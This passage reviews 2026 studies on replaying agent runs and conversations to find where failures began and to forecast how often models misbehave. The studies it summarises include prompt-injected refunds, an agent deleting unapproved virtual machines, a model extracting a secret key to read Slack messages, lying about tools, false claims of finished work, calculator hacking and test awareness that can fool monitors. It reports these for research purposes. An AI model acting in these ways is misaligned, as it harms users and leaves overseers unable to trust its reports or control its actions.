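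The average trace had 144 sentences, so resampling at every sentence takes about 14,400 continuations, or 100 per sentence. A reviewer could avoid most of these by testing only the few sentences that seem to set the direction of the reasoning, such as "The exclusion for empty houses probably applies". She also needs a model that can continue from a partial reasoning trace, which many hosted services don't allow.

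### Replacing one turn in a conversation

A chatbot's earlier replies become part of the prompt for its later ones, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models on the same tasks with all the instructions in one message and with them spread over several. The models' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.14 to 0.22 lower when the instructions were spread over several messages.

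Li and colleagues tested whether the models' own replies were part of the problem by replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", keeping the user's messages, and having the model write its final answer again. The average score across 2,973 conversations rose by only 0.027, but many individual results changed. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures.

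The replacement also made the conversation shorter, which could help by itself. In a smaller set of conversations, Li and colleagues therefore repeated the word until the filler was as long as the original reply. The improvement was almost the same, 0.068 compared with 0.069 for the single word, so the shorter conversation doesn't explain it.

A method called Turn Surgery replaces one of the model's replies at a time in a recorded conversation. The user's messages stay the same, but the model regenerates all its later replies. In 63.7% of 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version, at least one replacement improved the final score.

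That figure overstates the effect of the replaced replies, because each conversation had about six replacements and had already gone badly. If rerunning a conversation unchanged had a 15% chance of improving its score, six tries would produce at least one improvement 62% of the time.

Li and colleagues checked for this in 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, by also regenerating the later replies without replacing anything. The replacements raised the average score by 0.085 more than these unedited replays did. Of 219 replacements, 57 did better than the unedited replay, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference. So earlier replies do affect this model, but most single replies have no effect.

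Individual results were also unstable. Li and colleagues took the replacement with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more at temperature zero. Only 43 of the 60 replacements had the same effect (better, worse or no change) in all three runs. A reviewer should therefore repeat both the edited and the unedited version before blaming a particular reply.

The method can't show how the user would have responded to a different reply. Suppose the insurer's chatbot told the householder that the policy had no exceptions, and she stopped asking. If the reviewer replaces that reply, the replay still contains the messages she sent after giving up, so it measures only how the reply affected the model.

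### How much whole agent runs vary

Before looking for the step that caused an agent to fail, the reviewer should know how often the agent fails when nothing changes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this at Princeton in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models were tested on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The study left out 24 other airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors.

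The agents attempted each task five times with the original instructions and also with five paraphrases. Rabanser and colleagues calculated the consistency of the outcome as

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. The measure is strict, since one deviating run costs a task almost two thirds of its score. It also has a floor, because an agent that succeeded or failed at random would average 0.2 over five runs.

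Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones weren't reliably better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. This makes it hard to find what caused a failure by comparing a failed run with a successful one, since step 12 in one may have no counterpart in the other.

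For paraphrases, the measure is

prompt robustness = the smaller of 1 and (accuracy with paraphrases / accuracy with original wording)

If paraphrasing lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, robustness is 0.9. The score is capped at 1, so it doesn't show any improvement from paraphrasing. Models differed widely on this measure, but most handled simulated tool failures and renamed data fields well, even though these might seem more disruptive than changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

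Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They tested only one agent design per benchmark, and newer models have come out since. The reviewer can estimate a failure rate by repeating whole runs, but she can't identify which step is responsible for the failures that way.

### Redrawing one step of an agent run

An agent often decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The decision that caused the harm was made at the second step, before the refund was issued.

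Shah's method tests each step in turn:

1. Keep all the recorded steps before step k.
2. Have the same model choose step k again from the same prompt.
3. Let the agent continue to the end of the task.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the outcome is bad.
5. Compare that share with the recorded outcome.

Only the random draw changes in step 2, so the result shows how much the outcome depended on what the agent happened to choose at that point. The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model.

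Redrawing an early step causes difficulty because it also redraws every later one. Suppose the insurer's agent opens the claim form, reads or skips a letter from the hospital, then writes its recommendation. It skips the letter 60% of the time. It always recommends refusal when it skips the letter and payment when it reads it. In the recorded run, it skipped the letter and recommended refusal.

| Step redrawn | Steps kept | Refusals |
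|---|---|---|
| Open the claim form | none | 60% |
| Decide whether to read the letter | opening the form | 60% |
| Write the recommendation | opening the form, skipping the letter | 100% |

Opening the form seems to matter as much as skipping the letter, because redrawing that step gives the agent another chance to read the letter. The size of the effect therefore can't identify the cause. Shah instead chooses the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, and calls it the point of commitment. Here that step is the decision about the letter, because once the agent has skipped it, redrawing the recommendation changes nothing.

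This rule works well in the example because the last step has no effect. In practice, the last step, writing the recommendation, might change the outcome in 2% of cases. Twenty replays would probably miss this effect, and the rule would select the decision about the letter. Several thousand replays would distinguish the effect from zero, and the rule would select the last step instead. Reporting the effect at every step and looking for a large drop would be safer.

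### Sharing blame between two steps

Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Shah built an artificial case of this and used Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method adds the mistakes in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the chance of a bad outcome.

The published total for this case, 0.91, implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. If the software redraws both steps, the outcome is bad 9% of the time. Keeping one mistake and redrawing the other step raises this to 30%, an increase of 21 percentage points. Keeping the other mistake as well raises it to 100%, a further 70 points. Averaged over both orders, each mistake adds 45.5 points, and together they account for the full rise from 9% to 100%.

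Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistaken steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant one. Redrawing steps one at a time would overstate their combined effect. Redrawing the first mistake also redraws the second and lowers the chance of a bad outcome by 91 percentage points, while redrawing only the second lowers it by 70. These add up to 161 points, but the two steps together account for only 91.

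The number of combinations doubles with each added step, so the software samples random orders instead of trying every combination. Even so, a run with dozens of steps would need a great many replays.

Shah validated the method only on two synthetic cases with known causes. The method gave the right answer in both, but the cases were far simpler than a real agent run, and the demonstrations used simulated tools. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that Shah does not report how often the replays matched the recorded actions. It is still unknown whether the method finds the right step when a real agent fails a long task.

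### Why a repair needs a placebo

To test whether correcting a suspected step would have prevented a failure, an engineer can make the correction and let the agent continue. A success is not enough to show that the correction helped, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without it.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rerunning a failed task repairs it, using 536 recorded failures by multi-agent systems on web tasks. Rerunning the whole task, either without guidance or with comments on the failed answer, repaired at most 6.90% of the failures within three attempts. A useless correction could therefore have seemed to fix up to about 37 of them. Nearly a third of the unguided reruns did not reproduce the original failure, and since so few reruns succeeded, many of these must have failed in a different way.

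One method replays the recorded run up to a suspicious step, adds a correction based on what went wrong there, and lets the agents continue. It repaired 20.15% of the failures with one attempt each. This clearly improves on rerunning the whole task, but some runs might also have recovered if the agents had continued from the same step without the correction.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add the missing control. They restore the agent's environment to the moment before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with a corrected one, and let the agent continue five times. Then they restore the same moment again, repeat the agent's original action, and let it continue another five times. This second set is the placebo replay. The score is

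causal repair = (1/k) Σ_j Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ_j Y_j(t, a)

where t is the step, a′ the corrected action, a the original action, and k the number of continuations, here five. Y_j is 1 if continuation j completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting the placebo removes the successes that the agent would have had without the correction, including any that come from the restart itself.

In one recorded run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because an email was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models that diagnosed the run rewrote the email at step 43. With each rewrite, the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the placebo, so these models scored +60 or +80 points. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, and the agent never succeeded. With the placebo at that step, the agent succeeded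 in three of five continuations, so this model scored −60. The changed refund probably did harm, but it would have seemed to have no effect without the placebo for comparison.

### What the 13 models could repair

Canale and Soulis built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents running on small models handled refunds, product recalls and stock. A program checked the shop's final state exactly, so the results didn't depend on a model grader. They kept a failed run only if fresh attempts usually failed too, and if at least four of five placebo replays from the first irreversible action also failed. This left 62 runs, averaging 66 steps each.

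Each of the 13 models was given a whole run, was told that the run had failed but not why, and had to name one step and one replacement action. The models couldn't send the agent any advice. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Success after the correction | Causal repair (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | +51.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.5% | +48.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.6% | +45.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7% | +42.9 |
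| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.2% | +42.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | +36.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | +32.3 |
| Random step, original action | 27.7% | −0.6 |

The last row shows how much the placebo matters. With no correction, agents recovered only 3.5% of the time when replayed from the first irreversible action, but 27.7% of the time from a randomly chosen step, even though the failures had been selected for being stable. The placebo therefore has to start at the same step as the correction. Using a placebo can also change a comparison between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's corrections led to success almost as often as Kimi K3's, but more of DeepSeek's successes would have happened without the correction.

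The table does not reliably rank the models. The 13 models form 78 pairs, and about four of those pairs would look significantly different by chance at the usual 5% level even if all the models were equally good. After Canale and Soulis corrected for this, none of the 78 differences was significant. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort. At the highest setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from +32.3 to +47.4, which would have put it fourth.

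A model's diagnosis of a single run was less stable than its overall score. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time with the same prompt, it chose the same step in 74% of them. With a reworded prompt, it chose the same step in 71%, so rewording added little to the variation that came from repeating the diagnosis. Between the two sets of diagnoses made with the same prompt, the overall score differed by 3.5 points, but the score for an individual failure differed by an average of 21 points. A reviewer who asks a model where a run went wrong should ask more than once.

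Five continuations are also too few to show whether a correction beat the placebo in a single case. If the correction succeeds three times out of five and the placebo never does, the score is +60. But if the two were equally good, all three successes would still come from the correction about one time in twelve.

Correcting a step can rescue a run even if the original mistake was elsewhere. Suppose an agent fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step could rescue the run, and Canale and Soulis would give full credit for either correction. An engineer who wants to prevent similar failures would care more about step 5.

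Older tests instead score a diagnosis by whether it names the step that a human or model annotator chose. Always naming the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time on several of these tests, according to a study by Naagarajan and Streif that Canale and Soulis cite. But under replay, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from +45.2 to +28.1 when it had to correct the last step of every run.

There were five failures that none of the 13 models ever repaired. Some of these may have needed more than one correction, which the rules didn't allow. The results also come from a single simulation, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failed runs.

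### Explaining a failure and preventing one

In a second experiment, Canale and Soulis tested whether models could stop a failure as it happened. A supervising model followed a recorded run, saw each irreversible action before the agent took it, and could replace one action per run. The experiment mixed 25 successful runs with the 62 failures, and the model wasn't told whether a run would fail.

Four models were tested in both experiments. Three of them did about as well at repairing failures afterwards as at preventing them live. GPT-6.1 Sol did better at repairing them, scoring +45.2 when it diagnosed the failures afterwards and +30.6 as a live supervisor on the same runs. The gap, calculated from unrounded scores, was 14.5 points and remained statistically significant after correction for the four comparisons.

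The narrower choice of steps doesn't seem to explain this, because 90% of Sol's valid diagnoses already named a step at which a live supervisor could have acted. Its live interventions tended to come early, and 81% of them made the agent read something instead of correcting the action it was about to take. The agent could still make the same mistake after reading. Sol also wrote only about 1,000 tokens per decision, while the two best supervisors wrote about 5,900 and 8,700, so it may have reasoned less about each decision.

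One of those two was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model. An insurer that chose a supervisor for its agents by how well each candidate explained old failures might choose the wrong one. Only one of four models showed the gap, so it is too early to say how common it is.

### When a causal claim needs an executed replay

In many studies of agent failures, a person or a model reads the finished record and names a cause without running any of these tests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that this isn't enough to support a claim that an agent did something because of its history. They want researchers to restore the agent's state, change only the part of the history that the explanation names, and let the same agent continue. They would also accept a less demanding method of estimating the effect if researchers have validated it against executed replays. In either case, they want a measurement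 of how faithfully the replay reproduces the original run.

In a collection of attacks on agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no clear difference between attacks delivered through responses from online services and those delivered through local files, after adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at. Service responses had delivered 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also 84.6% of the test cases they could classify. A record of only the successful attacks could therefore misleadingly suggest that service responses are especially dangerous.

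An executed replay can also separate causes that look identical in the record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues that presented the same wrong statement either as the model's own reasoning or as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. Models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct the statement openly when it was presented as coming from one of the other sources. Only changing the source could reveal its effect, because the wording stayed the same.

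But editing only the history can create a situation that could never have occurred. Suppose the insurer's agent wrongly marked a claim as closed. If the reviewer deletes that step from the history but leaves the database as it was, the agent will find the claim closed, with no step in its history that closed it. To measure the full effect of the mistake, she has to restart the run from before it happened, with the database restored to that point.

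The main objection to the standard is the resources it requires. In the first *ReplayRCA* experiment, 13 models each diagnosed 62 failures, so running five continuations per diagnosis would take about 4,000 runs, before any placebos. The agents in that experiment were small, cheap models in a simulation. According to Canale and Soulis, using a frontier model as the agent would take 10 to 100 times as much computing. Shah's method excludes tools with real side effects, so an insurer would need a realistic copy of its systems to test an agent that pays claims.

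In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a test that needs less computation. They keep the run fixed up to one decision, edit what the model sees at that point, and sample only its next action, several times with the edit and several times without. The software doesn't have to carry out the sampled actions or continue the run. This could show that the insurer's agent asks for the hospital letter more often when the claims handler's note is missing, but not whether the agent would then recommend payment.

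Pakhomov and Nijkamp are right about causal claims, but a reviewer doesn't always need to make one. The record alone can show that the agent never opened the hospital letter, and the insurer should fix that whether or not it changed this recommendation. If the cause is in dispute, she could use the cheaper test to find the decisions that respond to a change, then run full replays with placebos on only those. If the insurer has no safe copy of its systems, she should describe the handler's note only as a possible cause.

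Even well-run replays can't always establish what caused the decision on a single claim. Suppose the system recommends refusal in 95% of replays with the note and 30% without it. The note clearly makes refusal more likely, but the system sometimes recommends refusal without it, so the replays can't prove that the refusal of this householder's claim depended on the note.

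## Replaying conversations from deployed systems

Before a company releases a new model, it can replay conversations that people had with the previous one and have the new model write the next reply. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and uses the replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave, then checks the forecast after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on four ChatGPT models, the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4.

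### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message as the prefix and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
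4. Have a model grader count each known kind. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare.

Most safety tests use prompts that someone wrote or selected because they tend to cause failures. These tests can show what a model does in difficult situations, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. A random sample of real conversations can give that rate directly.

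Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the other three models. They tracked 20 categories, 11 of which covered harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as making up a tool's results or promising to keep working in the background. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled only the last reply in each conversation.

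The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's own staff, the coding agent Codex and everything sent through the programming interface. For technical reasons, it also excluded conversations with attached files. It would have excluded the insurer's requests both because the insurer's software uses the programming interface and because its claims consist largely of documents.

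The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would react or where the conversation would go next. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

### What the forecasts got right

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, made up of real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. The two could be compared on nine categories of harmful content over three launches. In 13 of those 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

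The gap is less impressive than it looks. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where those prompts produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without that category, the simulation got 9 of 10 cases right and the difficult prompts got 7. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation got 20 right and the difficult prompts got 16.

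Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and launch. The correlation is high mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so almost any sensible forecast would put the categories in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

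OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own trace treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
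| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method was most accurate at predicting lying about tools. The rate of such lying more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly.

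### Where the forecasts failed

The simulation did not beat the assumption of no change overall. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues calculated for each category

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N the number of real replies in the sample and K the number that contained the misbehaviour. The loss is low when the forecast makes the observed count likely. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, and the statistical test gave no support for the claim that it was better (p = 0.66).

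It did better where rates changed a lot. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI emphasises the first group because large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows before release which categories will be in that group. A developer who sees a forecast of a large increase needs to know how likely that increase is, and the success rate among increases that did happen doesn't provide that probability.

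The history of the forecasts also weakens the case. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The main analysis uses the April forecasts. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the assumption of no change (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

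Williams and colleagues found and corrected two mistakes that had made the baselines look worse than they were. The April forecasts still did better than the difficult prompts after the corrections (p = 0.047), but they caution against treating this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance in sampling can't explain the gap, because 200,000 conversations would contain three or four cases at the forecast rate and about 70 at the actual rate. Taken at face value, the forecast also implied a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate rose.

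Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the method can discover new problems. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when Williams and colleagues simulated that launch afterwards, their automated search found it. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period. OpenAI could therefore have discovered the behaviour by running the simulation before launch, but two models later the method's estimate of how common it would be was far off.

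One success is little evidence of how many new problems the search would miss. For GPT-5.4, the team concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, or 20 in the 700,000 they sampled. This assumes that their search finds anything that appears at least ten times, which they could not verify. The method cannot yet reliably catch rarer failures, since one that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at one in 200,000 messages and continues to use adversarial tests for rarer dangers.

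### Separating the replay from the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs for real users, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4.

They write 5.4→5.2 for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from conversations with GPT-5.2, which is the forecast, and 5.4→5.4 for the rate when it answers prefixes from its own conversations. Then

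forecast / actual = (5.4→5.2 / 5.4→5.4) × (5.4→5.4 / actual)

The first factor on the right measures the effect of using older conversations, since only the source of the prefixes differs. In the second, the model and the type of conversation are the same, and only the replay environment differs from real use. If the replay were perfect, the second factor would be 1, apart from sampling noise. This factor plays the same role for a whole service as the reviewer's unchanged replays do for a single claim.

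The replay environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Errors from the environment and from other sources can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't guarantee a faithful replay.

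Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT users. They say they have since fixed this. Even a company that replays its own model on its own computers can evidently have problems like those described in the previous sections, where server load, hidden settings and a changed date in the prompt can alter outputs.

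Removing personal details may also change the outputs. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, a safety report published with that model in April 2026, OpenAI suspects that this step causes responses to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts. It calls the replay method "still experimental" and acknowledges that some estimates have significant biases.

The age of the conversations also mattered, though less. In the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more within one model's time in service than between successive models. Some of that variation came from changes OpenAI made during that time, such as updates to the system instructions. Williams and colleagues sampled from the whole period, but now think the most recent conversations would have been a better choice.

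An insurer could use the same design before switching models. It would first replay last month's claims with the current model and compare the refusal rate with the original rate. If the system originally refused 12% of claims but refuses 18% in the replay, something in the replay is wrong. If the new model also refuses 18% of those claims in the replay, the insurer shouldn't conclude that it is stricter. Comparing the two models in the same replay removes much of this error, provided it affects both equally.

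### Simulated tools

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on the outside world. OpenAI can't run an unreleased model on live systems to find out whether it would delete something, and the stored tool results cover only the calls that the old model made. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tool results.

They tested this on about 120,000 recorded tasks from OpenAI employees who used Codex. To make the invented results realistic, they gave the simulating model four aids:

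- the original run, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any errors;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could execute commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their results from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge model was then given a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. Without any of the aids, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 also gave misbehaviour rates that were, according to OpenAI, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The similarity in misbehaviour rates is more important, because a continuation can look real to a judge and still lead the agent to behave differently.

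Later simulations were slightly easier to spot. The judge picked the simulated run as the real one 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge in both cases and is newer than the original judge, so the simulations may not have become worse.

The simulation predicted an increase in serious misbehaviour from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious misbehaviour means actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking. OpenAI reports that monitoring of real use by its staff showed an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped programs that were running and forcibly removed working copies of code.

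By contrast, Astra did better than Sol in the next comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that both models continued the same 54,218 internal tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's continuations (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

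The monitor relies heavily on the reasoning trace, and the same system card reports that Astra's traces are less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from the monitor missing misbehaviour. Such misses are a bigger problem for subtle deception than for deleted files, because OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can often detect highly destructive actions without the trace.

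The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cites a rate of 0.00251 for Sol from the GPT-5.6 system card, or about one task in 400, which it describes as high for an agent meant to work unsupervised. On the later set of tasks, after the monitoring had also changed, the same model's rate was about half that. Neither rate necessarily applies to customers, who use the agent for different work.

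### Whether models take replays for tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for several kinds of conventional test. The conventional tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

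They also searched the reasoning traces for signs that the model was thinking about how someone would grade or monitor it. They found such signs in 0.12% of real conversations, a similar share of simulated ones, and up to 76% of runs on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

There is more reason to doubt replays of agents with simulated tools. In the Codex replays, Astra's traces showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from a mix of models, so Astra may raise the possibility more often in real use too. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but this excluded only the tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion.

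The average rate at which a model suspects a test can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a model rarely suspects a test when someone asks for a recipe but often does when it finds an unprotected password. The overall rate will be low, but the forecast of how often the model misuses passwords may still be wrong. Reporting the rate separately for tasks where the model could have seriously misbehaved would help.

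Even so, replays seem to raise less suspicion than invented scenarios. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested Astra in six environments of its own. According to the system card, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way.

The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in difficult cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to be available by accident and other language models simulated every tool. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. The institute can't yet say whether Astra would have done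 the same on a real network.

### Replaying public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. The participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the collectors publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 write a new final reply in 100,000 of these chats and compared the rates of misbehaviour with the rates in real use.

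Estimates from WildChat replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Comparisons based on these replays correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not accurate enough for a regulator to rely on heavily.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of them. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 appeared at a rate similar to the real one, although users in 2023 could not have been asking about it. In six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is to be expected, because two thirds of the sampled chats had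 at most two user messages and 3% were a single greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning trace. When the grader didn't have the trace, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because the grader can hardly detect uncertainty missing from the answer without seeing it in the trace.

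Since WildChat is public, anyone can replay the same chats with models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four laboratories and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned responses. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Ranking these 11 models by their replay results gave almost the same order as ranking them by their Petri scores, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

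It is unclear what this agreement means. Ordinary chats contain few opportunities for serious misbehaviour, so both methods may be measuring general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. Sheahan and Carroll also concede that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge and got nearly the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

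### What outsiders cannot check

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company that uses its own models to grade its own models. Williams and colleagues published their forecasts, scoring rules and aggregate rates, so anyone can recalculate the comparisons, but nobody outside the company can inspect the conversations, rerun the graders on them or confirm the real rates. One of the two mistakes the team corrected was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's real rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. The team found this error itself, and an outsider with only the published figure would have had little chance of finding it.

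Independent replication would need another laboratory to do the same with its own traffic. Williams and colleagues ask other companies to test how well public chats predict the behaviour of their models. Those tests would also show whether WildChat works only for OpenAI's models. Petri generates its own conversations, so it can't replace these tests or estimate how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

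Unlike an ordinary test score, a forecast can be checked against real rates after release, but OpenAI has not always been able to do this. It published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, then changed the simulation so much that, by the time of the GPT-5.6 system card, it considered a fair comparison of those forecasts with the real rates infeasible. It did compare GPT-5.5's real rates with a new replay of GPT-5.5's own conversations, and found a median error of a factor of 1.5. That measures how faithful the new replay is, not how accurate the April forecasts were. OpenAI says it will prioritise making this check possible for future models.

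## What agreement across replays says about correctness

OpenAI could check its forecasts against what its models did after release, but a reviewer with one disputed insurance claim has no known outcome to compare with. If 20 unchanged replays all recommend refusal, their agreement doesn't show that refusal is the right decision. Measures such as pass^k, which counts how often all k answers are right, don't help because they require the correct answer, which the reviewer is trying to find.

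Inferring correctness from agreement across replays assumes that a model's answers stay the same when they are right and vary when they are wrong. That is often true, but a model that has learned something false, or that misreads a document the same way every time, will repeat the same wrong answer.

### Majority answers and semantic entropy

In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency as a way to improve accuracy. The model answers a question several times, reasoning step by step, and the software keeps the most common final answer. Developers later began to treat the size of the majority as a measure of confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, writes it as

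C = n_maj / K

where K is the number of answers and n_maj the number that match the most common one. If 9 of 10 summaries recommend refusal, C is 0.9.

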